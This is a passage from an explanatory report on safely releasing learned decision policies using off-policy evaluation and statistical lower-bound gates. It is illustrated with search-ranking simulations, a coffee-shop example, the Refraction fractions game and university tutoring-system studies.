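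The old policy serves users at first. After each decision, SEA records the action, its probability and the reward, and uses them to adjust a new policy that is not yet running. It then computes two bounds from all the records so far, and hands control to the new policy if

lower bound for the new policy ≥ upper bound for the policy in service.

Both bounds use the empirical Bernstein formula from the first section, without truncation and with δ = 0.05. After a switch, SEA continues learning from the new policy's records, which include actions that the old policy rarely tried. Any later version has to beat the policy then in service, so the required performance rises with each release.

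Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given round, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with a probability of at least 90%, since each of its two bounds may fail 5% of the time. But their longest runs have 10 million rounds, and adding up the permitted errors over all of them leaves no guarantee for the run as a whole, as with long runs of Daedalus.

The proof has a second gap. SEA trains the new policy on the same records it uses to compute the bounds, but the theorem behind the bounds requires a policy chosen independently of those records. SEA's safety in practice therefore depends on how much slack the exact bounds have, which only experiments can show.

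### Simulated users made from labelled data

No real users took part in the experiments. For the classification tests, Jagerman and colleagues used three labelled data sets: USPS with 10 classes, 20 Newsgroups with 20, and RCV1 with 53. The policy picks a class for each item, and the reward depends on whether the class is correct.

The ranking tests used three collections of search queries, in which people had graded how relevant each document was.

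| Collection | Queries | Average documents per query |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 10,000 | 124 |
| Yahoo Webscope | 36,251 | 23 |
| Istella-s | 33,118 | 103 |

A simulated user is more likely to look at documents near the top of the list, and clicks on a document with a probability that depends on its grade. In the "position-biased" setting, this probability is 1 for the two highest grades and 0.1 for the rest. In the "near-random" setting, it rises only from 0.4 for an irrelevant document to 0.6 for the most relevant, so clicks carry little information. The learning algorithm is given the true probability that a user looks at each position, which a real search engine would have to estimate.

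The running totals of reward show roughly when SEA first switched, because until then its total matches the old policy's. With perfect feedback, the first switches came between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds on all six data sets. With position-biased clicks, they came in the same range on Webscope, but between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds on the other two collections. With near-random clicks, SEA didn't switch on any of the three collections in 10 million rounds.

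The next table shows the average gain in nDCG@10 per query, relative to the old policy, over 10 million queries. nDCG@10 scores the top ten results from 0 to 1. The second column of results is for a version of SEA that ignores the bounds and switches whenever the new policy's estimate is higher. The last column is for an online version of the standard ranking method RankSVM that starts from the old policy but explores without a gate.

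| Collection and clicks | SEA | SEA without bounds | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR, position-biased | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Webscope, position-biased | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Istella-s, position-biased | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| MSLR, near-random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| Webscope, near-random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Istella-s, near-random | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.014 |

Most of the evidence for a gate comes from the last row. On Istella-s with near-random clicks, learning without a gate lowered the score by an average of 0.068 over the first 10,000 queries, and it was still behind after 10 million. SEA lost nothing there, but it also stayed with the old policy on the other two collections, where learning without a gate brought large gains.

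The version without confidence bounds didn't switch on Istella-s either, so the bounds weren't the reason the loss was avoided there. Learning from the old policy's noisy clicks had apparently not produced a policy that even looked better. Across all the experiments, the version without bounds never performed worse than the old policy, and it often switched earlier than the version with bounds. On MSLR with position-biased clicks, using the bounds reduced the gain by about a third.

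Jagerman and colleagues saw no switch to a worse policy in any repetition. This is reassuring about SEA's two gaps, but the test was easy. They had trained the old ranking policy on only 0.1% of the training data to leave room for improvement, so bad candidates were probably uncommon, as in the tests of Daedalus2.

There was also little need for the gate in the classification tests, because most of the ungated methods stayed at or above the old policy's level. The main exception was a method that tries random classes at a fixed rate, which fell significantly behind the old policy on RCV1 when rewards were noisy.

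### Confidence sequences: a bet with no expected winnings

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each amount of data, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever excludes the true value. An operator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one for off-policy evaluation by imagining a sceptic who bets against possible values of the new policy's performance.

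The coffee shop's one-week records show how this works. With the same visit rates as before, 55% after a matching coupon and 45% after a mismatch, the coin toss averages 0.50. Suppose someone claims that the new policy, which matches with probability 0.9, also averages 0.50. The sceptic starts with £1, and each record multiplies her money by

1 + λ(wR − 0.50),

where wR is the weighted return and λ is the size of her bet, which she chooses before seeing the record. With λ = 0.1, a visit after a matching coupon multiplies her money by 1.13, a visit after a mismatch by 0.97, and a week without a visit by 0.95.

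If the claim is true, wR averages 0.50 and her expected winnings are zero. A player who starts with £1 and can't go into debt then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however long she plays. If the chance were higher, she could stop at £20 and expect to finish with more than £1, which is impossible when every bet is fair. This result is called Ville's inequality.

So if the sceptic ever reaches £20, the owner can reject the claim. The owner can also reject any lower value, because the same bets would have won even more against it. The current interval contains the values that have not yet been rejected in this way, and the policy passes the gate once the interval's lower end is above 0.50.

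The new policy's true average is 0.54. The table shows roughly how many records it takes to establish that this average is above 0.50.

| Chance of passing | t bound, one look | Betting, a look after every record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 2,400 | 3,900 |

Allowing unlimited looks therefore requires between 50% and 65% more records here, but the owner can release the policy as soon as the evidence is sufficient, without guessing the right sample size. The comparison somewhat favours the sceptic because she happens to have picked a sensible bet. With a poor choice of λ she would need more records, but the error rate would still be at most 5%.

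The algorithm uses earlier records to set the size of each bet. Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet, on the importance weight itself, which is known to average 1. This made the intervals narrower in their simulations. Over 500,000 simulated records, they compared the widths with those of an approximate interval meant for a single look at the data, and described the two as not too far apart.

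Other confidence sequences have wider margins. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one with an explicit formula, whose margin shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate. For 100,000 of the coffee shop's one-week records, that margin would be between 2.5 and 3 times that of a single t bound. The paper also gives a version that is much tighter in practice but has to be computed numerically.

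### A gated release after 657 records

Karampatziakis and colleagues also tested the method as a gate, again using labelled data instead of users. The policies had to recognise handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The old policy was a simple classifier with some random choice added, so that no importance weight could exceed 100. The new policy was a more flexible classifier whose accuracy was about 0.17 higher.

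Their sceptic bets on the difference between the policies. When the policy in service also collected the data, each record contributes (w − 1)R, which averages to the new policy's advantage and can't fall below −1. That lower limit allows an exact bound, whereas Jeunen and Ustimenko had to use a normal approximation for their differences. The new policy is released if the lower end of the interval rises above zero and discarded if the upper end falls below it.

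At 99% confidence, the lower end of the confidence sequence crossed zero after an average of 657 records over five runs. A live test, also analysed with a confidence sequence, needed 440 records, 220 from each policy. If the new policy had been the worse of the two, the live test would still have used 220 records from it and made about 37 extra mistakes. The off-policy gate would have rejected that policy without running it.

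So few records were enough largely because the improvement was large. The data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain of 0.017 would take on the order of 65,000 records. The live gains at ShareChat were well under 1%.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues remove several restrictions that would hinder a real service. Their intervals remain valid when the policy collecting the data changes as it learns, and they don't require knowing the largest possible weight. They can also compare any two policies exactly, including two that have never run, but the quantity used for this can be much noisier than the plain difference. For the earlier comparison of coupon policies that match with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, its variance would be about 0.50 per record instead of 0.02.

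They also deal with performance that changes over time. In one simulation, the policy's true value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the ordinary betting intervals missed the new value. A different construction correctly tracked the policy's average performance so far. But as in the hotel website example, past average performance can be a poor guide to future performance.

Steier recommends continuing to check the policy after release. He proposes tracking an upper bound on how far it falls short of the best possible policy, and halting deployment if the bound exceeds a set tolerance. Because this monitoring also involves repeated looks, the operator would eventually halt a good policy by mistake if each bound were valid only for a single look.

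### Two narrower intervals for a single look

If the gate is checked only once, some bounds are tighter than those in the first section, at least for one-step decisions. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, consider every distribution of weights and rewards under which the weights average 1 and the recorded data would not be too improbable. Each distribution implies a value for the new policy, and the interval runs from the lowest of these values to the highest.

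These distributions may include an extreme outcome absent from the data. For example, if every recorded member came in, the lower bound is still below 1, because the method allows for a member with a large weight who would have stayed at home. This helps most when there are few records relative to the largest possible weight.

The interval is approximate. It was tested by turning 40 classification data sets into logged decisions and computing 2,400 intervals with a nominal confidence of 95%.

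| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Typical width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Exact binomial interval | 99.6% | 2.89 |

Empirical likelihood intervals were thus about as narrow as those from the normal approximation and considerably more reliable. However, the misses in the table include upper bounds that are too low as well as lower bounds that are too high.

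Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, instead build a lower bound around weighted importance sampling, with a correction for that estimator's bias towards the old policy's performance. With a probability of at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, the new policy's value is at least

B · (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) ).

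The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias, and ε allows for noise in the weights. The analyst finds both by simulation, keeping the recorded situations, drawing new actions from the old policy many times, and measuring how much the weights vary. This bound is exact, but its proof assumes that exactly one action in each situation is correct and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. This assumption suits classification better than advertising, where a person might click on several of the offers or on none.

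In a simulated test with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, the bound stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions. It was considerably tighter than the other exact bounds tested when the permitted error was 10% or less. It was still far from tight, since the formula gives a margin of about 0.24 at 95% confidence, while a t bound would give about 0.03.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also found that empirical likelihood's lower bounds, though very close to the true value on average, varied so much that too many exceeded it at small permitted error rates. They then used each method to choose among three policies on eight real data sets, mostly at 99% confidence. The policies chosen using their own bound had an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while those chosen using empirical likelihood averaged between 0.21 and 0.71. Two of the three candidates had been trained to maximise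 estimates of their own performance, which makes a noisy bound especially likely to overstate their value.

Neither bound stays valid under daily rechecking. To check more than once, an operator would need to divide the permitted error among the checks, and empirical likelihood did badly when the permitted error was smaller.

### Microsoft's decision services

Several of these researchers worked at Microsoft, which sold the Decision Service, an industrial platform for learning from logged decisions. Karampatziakis and colleagues modelled their empirical-likelihood experiments on the platform's operations. This connects the research to a working system, but it does not establish that the Decision Service used a lower bound to decide which policies to release.

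Azure Personalizer, a Microsoft cloud service that chose content for each user of a customer's app, came closer to an automatic gate. Microsoft's *Personalizer Auto-Optimize (Preview)* describes a feature that searched for better learning settings, such as how often to try random actions, and applied them automatically. Microsoft says the feature used "strict criteria" to make a loss of reward unlikely. These criteria served the same purpose as a gate, but they may not have included a lower bound with a stated confidence.

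Customers could also compare settings themselves on past logs and apply an optimised version, which immediately replaced the current one. Microsoft told them that settings with better rewards in an offline evaluation would yield better results online. The comparisons at Criteo and Spotify suggest that Microsoft was too confident.

Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and lists the service for retirement on 1 October 2026. It advised existing customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source project. Those who move must run the software, and any gate, themselves.

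## Refraction: a fractions game whose new level order was tested on 2,000 students

Refraction, a puzzle game that teaches fractions, lets researchers compare offline estimates with live tests for a policy that makes up to six decisions per person. Researchers could make the same comparison at Bing, Criteo and Spotify, but each record there held only one decision. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11,300 players to choose a new way of ordering the game's levels. They then tested it on real players alongside three alternatives.

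In Refraction, a game made by the University of Washington's Center for Game Science, players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to each target spaceship, which takes both fractions and spatial reasoning. More than 500,000 people had played it, online and in classrooms, but many of the online players quit early. The researchers, several of them at the Center, wanted a level order that would keep more people playing.

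### Six choices and a reward for carrying on

After two introductory levels, the game has seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, each a set of two to four levels. The policy chooses six of the seven concepts, one at a time and without repeats, and a test level follows the sixth. A level that uses an advanced feature can't come before the tutorial on that feature, which reduces the number of possible orders from 5,040 to 560.

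A policy can also adapt the level order to the player. The game computes 180 measurements of how someone played a level, including the number of moves, the time taken and the shape of their path from one board position to the next. Players can return to any of 25 levels at any time, so the policy has 4,500 measurements available each time it chooses a level.

The reward is 1 for each concept the player completes after the first, for a maximum of 5. The last concept counts only if the player also completes the test level. The first concept earns nothing because many players leave early for reasons that the level order can't affect, such as disliking this kind of game.

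The records came from BrainPOP, an educational website for schoolchildren. For about six weeks, the game picked each concept at random from those the rules allowed, and 11,300 players reached the first of these choices.

### How the offline evaluation worked

Most of the candidate policies make a definite choice at each point, so a player's record counts only while the random order matches the policy's choices. If the rules allow three concepts at the first choice and four at the second, a player who matches both times has a weight of 3 × 4 = 12, and the weight becomes zero after any mismatch.

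Mandel and colleagues weighted each reward using only the choices made up to that point, as Thomas did in his second advertising simulator. A player who matched the first three choices but not the fourth therefore still contributes the rewards for the second and third concepts. Under the assumptions used for the tables below, this reduces the variance about tenfold compared with weighting the whole trajectory at once.

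They rejected weighted importance sampling because its bias seemed undesirable where the stakes are high. The bias might have been acceptable here, because it shifts estimates towards the performance of the old policy, random order, which was also one of the baselines.

The second part of the method deals with changes in who plays. During a school holiday, for example, only some kinds of student play from home. The researchers divided the six weeks of records into five blocks of consecutive days. For each block, they trained a policy on the other four and tested it on that block. A random split would have put holiday players in both the training and test data, so a policy that suited only them could have scored well.

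This checks whether a policy works in a period missing from its training data, which is slightly easier than working in the future. For every block except the last, the training data include days after the test block. Only the last block resembles a real release, where all the training data were collected before the policy is used.

Finally, within each block, the researchers subtracted the random policy's average from the candidate's score. Suppose random order earned 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0 in the five blocks, and a candidate earned 0.2 more in each. The candidate's raw scores vary so much that its advantage would be hard to see, but the differences are all 0.2.

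The subtraction removes changes that affect both policies, but hardly any of the noise from the importance weights. Nearly all of that noise is in the candidate's estimate, because data from random-order players needs no weights when estimating the random policy, whose average was already precise. At ShareChat, by contrast, estimating the difference helped because the two policies were similar and gave the same records similar weights.

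### Better models of students, worse policies

The researchers compared 24 learned policies with random order and with the order that the game's designers had chosen and extensively playtested. Some of the learned policies gave everyone the same order, while others adapted to the player. The one with the highest score worked as follows:

1. A neural network with 100 internal units learned to predict from the measurements how much longer a player would stay.
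2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduced the output of those units to two numbers.
3. A statistical model used the two numbers to infer which of ten hidden states a player was in, and learned how each concept moved players between states.
4. A planning algorithm used this model to choose the next concept.

As the number of hidden states rose from 5 to 20, the model became better at predicting the behaviour of players it had not been trained on. But the estimated reward of the resulting policy peaked at 10 states and was lower at 15 and 20. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this drop, because it would have made the predictions for those players worse.

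Mandel and colleagues explain it with a robot that makes tea. A model of the kettle can become more accurate by predicting the exact temperature of lukewarm water, but the robot only needs to know whether the water is boiling. Similarly, a student model can get better at predicting details of play that don't matter for choosing the next concept. A team that chose the model that best fit the data would have picked one with 20 states and, by these estimates, released a weaker policy.

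The size of the effect is uncertain because the reward estimates are noisy and the paper doesn't test the difference between 10 and 15 states. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact peak, because predictive accuracy and policy performance are different quantities.

The researchers also tried all 560 fixed orders and kept the one with the highest weighted score on the training data. On unseen blocks, it did worse than an order built from the best adaptive policy's most common choice at each point. Linear policies trained to maximise the weighted score also did poorly, perhaps partly because they were too simple. Both searches had probably chosen policies that scored well on the training data by chance.

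The designers' order scored below random order.

### What a 95% bound would have looked like

Mandel and colleagues chose the policy with the best unbiased estimate and judged the uncertainty by how much that estimate varied across the five blocks. They did not compute a formal lower bound or set a threshold that a policy had to meet before release.

Their chart does show 95% intervals, calculated from the five block scores. Mandel (2017), in *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, adds that they used Excel's Confidence function, which multiplies the standard error by 1.96. With five scores, the multiplier should be 2.78. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 88% of the time.

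Under the same assumptions, the lower end alone would be too high about 6% of the time, so it could have served as a rough 94% lower bound for a single candidate chosen in advance. But there were 24 candidates, and the researchers had designed some of them after seeing how others scored.

The paper doesn't list the weights, but it contains enough information for a rough calculation of the usual bounds under two assumptions. The first is that the rules allowed about 2.9 concepts at every choice, which gives 560 orders in total. The second is that 55% of players under the new policy complete the second concept, and 41%, 30%, 20% and 11% complete the later ones in turn. These shares are invented, but they add up to 1.57, roughly the average reward in the live test.

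| Concept completed | Weight of a matching player | Matching players in all 11,300 records | Matching players in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8 | 750 | 150 |
| Third | 24 | 200 | 39 |
| Fourth | 68 | 50 | 10 |
| Fifth | 195 | 12 | 2 |
| Sixth | 560 | 2 | 0.4 |

So the evidence about the early concepts is fairly good, but the estimate for the sixth depends on about two people. The next table shows the resulting 95% margins, in concepts. The gain in the live test was 0.38.

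| Records used | Student t | Truncated empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| One block, 2,260 players | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| All 11,300 players | 0.25 | 0.6 |

If the policy had been fixed beforehand and evaluated on all the records, an estimate equal to the live gain would have passed with the t test, with a certified gain of about 0.13, but failed with the exact bound. These margins may be too small, because an order that kept more options open at each step would have been rarer in the records, and its margins could be nearly twice as wide.

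The single-block row applies to the policy that the researchers released. Their method produced five policies, one for each split, and they released the one that beat random order by the most on its own test block, which was the only unseen data for that policy. A t margin of 0.56 is larger than the live gain, so a gate would probably have rejected the policy.

The winning score was probably inflated too. If all five policies had been equally good, a standard error of 0.34 would make the highest score about 0.40 too high on average. Choosing the policy with the highest score may therefore have been little better than choosing at random, although the chosen policy could still be good if all five were.

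Emma Brunskill, one of the Refraction researchers, later studied this problem in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022). With 1,000 trajectories from a simulator of sepsis treatment, the same learning method could produce policies of very different quality depending on which trajectories went into the training half. Brunskill and her colleagues recommend scoring each learning method on many random splits, choosing the method with the best average, and using it to train a final policy on all the data.

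For Refraction, this would have meant retraining the ten-state model on all 11,300 players. The final policy would probably have been better, but no unseen records would have been left for computing its lower bound, so a gate would have needed new data.

### Why late rewards are easy to miss

Noise can also favour one kind of policy over another. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, shows that choosing the policy with the highest unbiased estimate can select the worse of two policies more than half the time. The paper gives educational games as a possible example, because players can leave whenever they like.

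In the researchers' simulated example, half the trajectories have 2 steps and half have 80. One policy does well on the short trajectories and the other on the long ones. When the researchers ran the policies, the median averages were 1.4 for the first and 39.5 for the second, but the median importance-weighted estimates were 0.98 and 0.01. The far better policy looked almost worthless because hardly any of the recorded long trajectories matched its choices closely enough to count.

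This problem is much milder with six choices. If a policy keeps players in the game for the fifth and sixth concepts, its extra reward comes at a stage where the records contain a dozen matching players or fewer, so most data sets of this size would understate its advantage. The offline comparison may therefore have missed a better candidate.

### The live test on 2,000 players

The researchers ran four policies at the same time: random order, the designers' order, the adaptive policy and the fixed order extracted from the adaptive policy. They stopped when each had 500 players.

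Players under the adaptive policy earned an average reward 32% higher than players given a random order or the designers' order. The difference was 0.38 concepts, or about one level of the game, which implies averages of about 1.57 and 1.19 concepts.

The researchers tested significance with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares players' ranks instead of their average rewards and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The published test statistics also show how often a player under each policy would outscore one who got the levels in random order, counting a tie as half a win.

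| Policy | Chance of outscoring a random-order player | p-value against random order |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 55% | 0.002 |
| Extracted fixed order | 53% | 0.112 |
| Designers' order | 49% | 0.389 |

The adaptive policy also beat the designers' order (p < 0.0001). Both of its wins would remain statistically significant after correcting for four tests, but the size of the improvement is not known precisely. With the drop-off assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the gain over random order is about 0.17 to 0.59 concepts, or 14% to 50%.

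It is less clear that adapting to each player caused the improvement. The paper does not report a test between the adaptive policy and the extracted fixed order, but their separate results against random order suggest a p-value of around 0.11.

Despite its 4,500 measurements, the adaptive policy mostly chose between two fixed level orders, giving each to about half the players based on how they had played the introduction. Players who did well seem to have started with halves, while those who struggled seem to have started with spatial reasoning, which involves no mathematics. Mandel and colleagues say this interpretation is hard to confirm precisely.

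All the live averages fell within the offline 95% intervals. In both the offline scores and the live test, the adaptive policy ranked first and the designers' order ranked below random order, though the live difference between those two baselines could easily be chance. The size of the prediction error is uncertain because the offline values appear only in a chart.

Mandel and colleagues give the method too much credit when they call the agreement unsurprising because the estimator is unbiased. An unbiased estimator can still have an interval that is too narrow, and picking the highest of 24 estimates introduces bias. The agreement is also a fairly weak check when the intervals are wide. The adaptive policy's interval describes the average of five policies, only one of which went live.

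### Why the offline comparison was feasible

The largest weight was around 560 because there were only six choices. It would have exceeded a billion with 20 choices and the same number of options for each. The tutorial rule also helped by removing eight ninths of the possible orders, which made matches more common.

Because the game chose levels at random while logging, the probability of each choice was known and no hidden factor influenced it. The records included every allowed first choice and many of the later combinations. The live test suggested that random ordering had done players little harm, since it performed about as well as the designers' order.

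A live test of all 24 candidates, with 500 players each, would have taken 12,000 players, about as many as the random log contained. By the rough calculation above, it would also have been more precise, with a t margin of about 0.18 for each comparison with an equally large random group. But the researchers could reuse the log. They invented their method of compressing the measurements after seeing earlier attempts fail, and could score it on the log without recruiting more players. The live test they did run then checked the result on new players.

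### What completed concepts say about learning

The reward measures how far players get in the game. The researchers did not test players' knowledge of fractions before and after the game, and considered it impractical to measure learning when players could quit at any time. They argue that players can't learn from a game they have stopped playing, and that completing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept, but they acknowledge that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error.

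The reward gives equal credit for every concept after the first, so two players with the same score may have seen quite different mathematics. The extracted fixed order, for example, leaves out fourths. Starting weaker players on spatial reasoning may give them the confidence to attempt fractions later, or it may keep them playing mainly by postponing the hard part. The number of completed concepts doesn't show which explanation is right. Studies of classroom tutors have used other outcomes, such as test scores.

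## Classroom tutoring systems: predicted gains and measured learning

A tutoring system used in a course can test students before and after they use it, so researchers can reward a policy for what students learn instead of how long they play. But this reward is a single noisy number, available only after the policy has made all its decisions, so researchers have often tried new teaching policies on simulated students first.

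### A fractions tutor that worked better on simulated students

A simulated student is a statistical model fitted to the records of real ones. In a common version, the student either knows a skill or doesn't, and has a fixed chance of learning it from each practice problem. A computer can search for the policy that teaches these simulated students best, then run it on them to predict how much real students will gain.

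In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill examine a fractions tutor. A student model predicted that a new teaching policy would improve learning, but an experiment with real students showed no such improvement. They argue that these predictions can be too high because real students don't learn the way the model assumes. A policy optimized for a particular model will look good in that model even if the model is wrong.

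For example, suppose a tutor has time to give eight problems to teach students to add fractions. The old policy gives four problems on equivalent fractions and then four on addition, and 58% of students learn addition. Two models can explain this figure. In one, every addition problem has a 19% chance of teaching addition to any student. In the other, each problem has a 30% chance of teaching its own skill, but only students who understand equivalent fractions can learn addition.

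| Policy | Share learning addition if the skills are independent | Share learning addition if it requires equivalent fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Four problems on each skill | 58% | 58% |
| Eight problems on addition | 82% | 0% |

A researcher who used only the independent-skills model would predict a large gain from dropping equivalent fractions. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the average test score under the old policy, because both models match that score.

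*Robust Evaluation Matrix* proposes filling in a table like this one before running an experiment, with a row for each policy and a column for each plausible student model. A policy that does well under every model is a better candidate for a trial than one that does well only under the model used to produce it. The paper's case studies show how the method could have raised doubts about the fractions policy and could identify a promising policy in a concept-learning task from earlier research.

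Even if a policy wins in all five models, the table gives no statistical guarantee, because the models are not a random sample of the ways students might learn. If all of them leave out forgetting, a policy may score best in every model even though its benefits disappear within a month. Running more simulated students makes each entry more precise but cannot correct an error that the models share.

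### How an unbiased estimate can favour the worse policy

Importance weights don't require a student model, but they can lead researchers to choose the wrong policy. The simplest example from Doroudi and colleagues involves a single decision between an action that always earns 0.1 and one that always earns 1. The old policy takes the poor action 90% of the time, so it earns 0.19 on average. The new policy always takes the good action, so it earns 1.

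A single record from the old policy has a 90% chance of showing the poor action. The new policy would never take that action, so its estimate is 0, while the old policy's is 0.1. The other 10% of the time, the new policy's estimate is 10. The new policy's estimates average 1, its true value, but 90% of the time the much worse old policy has the higher estimate.

More records help, but the number needed depends on how rare the good action is. In this example, the comparison favors the old policy whenever every record shows the poor action, which is more likely than not with up to six records. If the old policy took the good action only 1% of the time, that outcome would be more likely than not with up to 68 records. For a tutor that chooses at random among three options ten times, the comparison would more likely than not favor the old policy with up to about 41,000 students, if the new policy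 specifies one option for each choice and every return is positive.

In this case the new policy's lower bound will be too low to pass the gate, so the old policy will safely stay in use. The danger is greater when a team compares two new policies and releases the one with the higher estimate. A lower bound can still block the chosen policy if it is worse than the one in use, but the team can't use it to detect that they have picked the worse of two improvements.

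Doroudi and colleagues also show that the estimates can favour short-sighted policies. In their simulation, a policy can collect 1 point at every step, or give up points for nine steps to reach a place that gives 10 points a step. Over 200 steps, the patient policy earns roughly 1,730 points on average and the short-sighted one about 198. With 1,000 records from a policy that acts at random, ordinary importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling about 95%. A tutor faces a similar choice if hints help students finish the current problem but struggling without them leads to better results later.

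Sessions of different lengths create another bias, as in the earlier example with trajectories of 2 and 80 steps. To reduce it, Doroudi and colleagues compute a separate weighted estimate for each session length, then average the estimates in proportion to how common each length is. In simulations with 1,000 records, this method always chose the better policy, while both standard methods usually chose the worse one when the long sessions had 20 steps.

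This correction works when the policy doesn't affect how long students stay, but a tutor's policy often does. Suppose students gain 0.1 from a short session and 0.5 from a long one. Half of them leave early under the old policy, but only a fifth would under the new one. Using the old proportions gives an estimate of 0.30, but the new policy's true average is 0.42. Doroudi and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate the new proportions and say it needs more work.

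They also derive a condition that guarantees that choosing the policy with the higher estimate will pick the better policy at least half the time. For two policies that each fix ten three-way choices and differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, meeting the condition would require about 480 billion students.

### Four policies in a university probability tutor

Min Chi's group at North Carolina State University has spent several years studying a tutoring system for an undergraduate probability course. Before each problem, the policy decides whether the student will solve it alone, solve it with the tutor, or study a worked solution. All students get the same problems in the same order, so the policy makes the same number of decisions for each student who finishes.

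The reward is the normalised learning gain,

(score after − score before) / √(1 − score before),

with scores between 0 and 1. The second test includes six additional problems that combine several principles, so a gain near zero doesn't necessarily mean that students learned nothing.

Gao, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, analysed records from 1,307 students over seven semesters. In the first six, the tutor chose among the three options at random. The group calls this the expert policy because education researchers consider all three options useful. In the seventh semester, the tutor followed either this policy or one of three learned from the earlier records for each student.

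The best learned policy produced an average gain of 0.167, compared with 0.054 for the expert policy. For a student who scored 60% on the first test, the difference is about 7 percentage points on the second. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.12 after correcting for the fact that three learned policies were compared with the expert policy. The other two learned policies did not differ significantly from the expert policy.

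Gao and colleagues tried nine standard off-policy methods, and none identified the policy that did best in class. One gave all four policies the same estimate. Each of the other eight picked a learned policy other than the best one and predicted that it would significantly outperform the expert policy, but it did not. A team that relied on these predictions would have released a policy with no demonstrated benefit or harm.

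Little could be learned from the records, as the simple calculation in the table shows. It assumes about 1,150 students in the earlier semesters and ten random choices among three options for each student.

| Choices fixed by the new policy | Weight of a matching student | Expected number of matching students |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 43 |
| 5 | 243 | 5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.02 |

If a learned policy fixes every choice, the records probably include no student who was taught that way. At the university, any exact lower bound based on importance weights would have been useless for a policy that differed from random choice in most decisions. In Refraction, where the released policy raised the reward by 32%, Mandel and colleagues had about ten times as many records as the university study and only six choices to match.

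A fitted model can estimate a policy's value even when hardly any records match the policy's choices, but the estimate may be far too high. In a Stanford course project on tutoring data, Bora found that a learning algorithm had changed only about 11% of a policy's choices but raised the policy's estimated value by 60%. The estimate grew further as the policy became less random. A student project is weak evidence on its own, but one would expect this pattern when a policy moves away from what the records cover.

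### Reconstructing the missing rewards

The HOPE method tries to make better use of the records by working out which decisions contributed to each student's final gain:

1. A neural network gives every decision its own reward, such that each student's rewards add up to roughly the gain measured at the end.
2. At the decisions that seem to matter most, the method replaces this reward with an average from similar moments in the records of five similar students.
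3. Weighted importance sampling then estimates each policy's performance from the reconstructed rewards.

HOPE identified the best policy and estimated its gain at 0.176, close to the measured 0.167. It was less accurate for the expert policy, with an estimate of 0.008 against a measured 0.054. A version that averaged over randomly chosen students also picked the best policy, which suggests that the neural network accounts for much of HOPE's success.

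This comparison was made after the fact. All four policies ran in the seventh semester, and HOPE's estimate did not determine which of them students received. With only four policies and one semester, a random guess would have had a 25% chance of picking the winner.

It is also unclear how well the method would work in other courses. Reconstruction leaves the importance weights unchanged, so the estimate still depends on the few students whose records resemble what the new policy would do. Reconstruction probably helps by replacing those students' noisy test gains with smoother predictions, but this requires a good model again. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the right value as data accumulate, but the proof treats the reconstructed rewards as the true ones. Their lower and upper bounds are just the ends of the rescaled range, 0 and 1, so they cannot help decide whether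 to deploy a new policy.

### Choosing a different policy for each group of students

In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the best policy for each type of student. Their method groups students by how they first use the tutor. Within each group, it estimates how much each policy would improve on the old one, then gives new students the policy with the highest estimate for their group.

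Some groups are very small, so a neural network generates artificial records for them. These records can smooth out noise, but they can't add evidence about teaching sequences that nobody in the group received. The researchers describe their estimator as unbiased, but the proof covers only real records.

The study involved 1,288 students, of whom 140 completed the test semester. The paper describes deploying the selected policies, but according to its appendix, the tutor assigned the four policies at random, so the offline estimates did not determine what any student was taught. The three learned policies had qualified by passing a review by the department and independent instructors. The researchers then looked at students who happened to have received the policy their method would have chosen, which is a fair comparison because assignment was random.

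They report that their method improved learning by 208% over the lecturers' policy and by 136% over the policies that standard methods selected. The table shows the results by group, apparently with gains multiplied by 100.

| Group | Students in earlier semesters | Students in test semester | Gain under the new method's choice | Gain under the standard methods' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher performers, first group | 345 | 30 | 17.7 | Same policy |
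| Higher performers, second group | 678 | 92 | 13.6 | Same policy |
| Students who rushed between questions | 101 | 12 | 24.0 | −11.7 |
| Students who overused hints | 24 | 6 | 31.7 | −19.9 |

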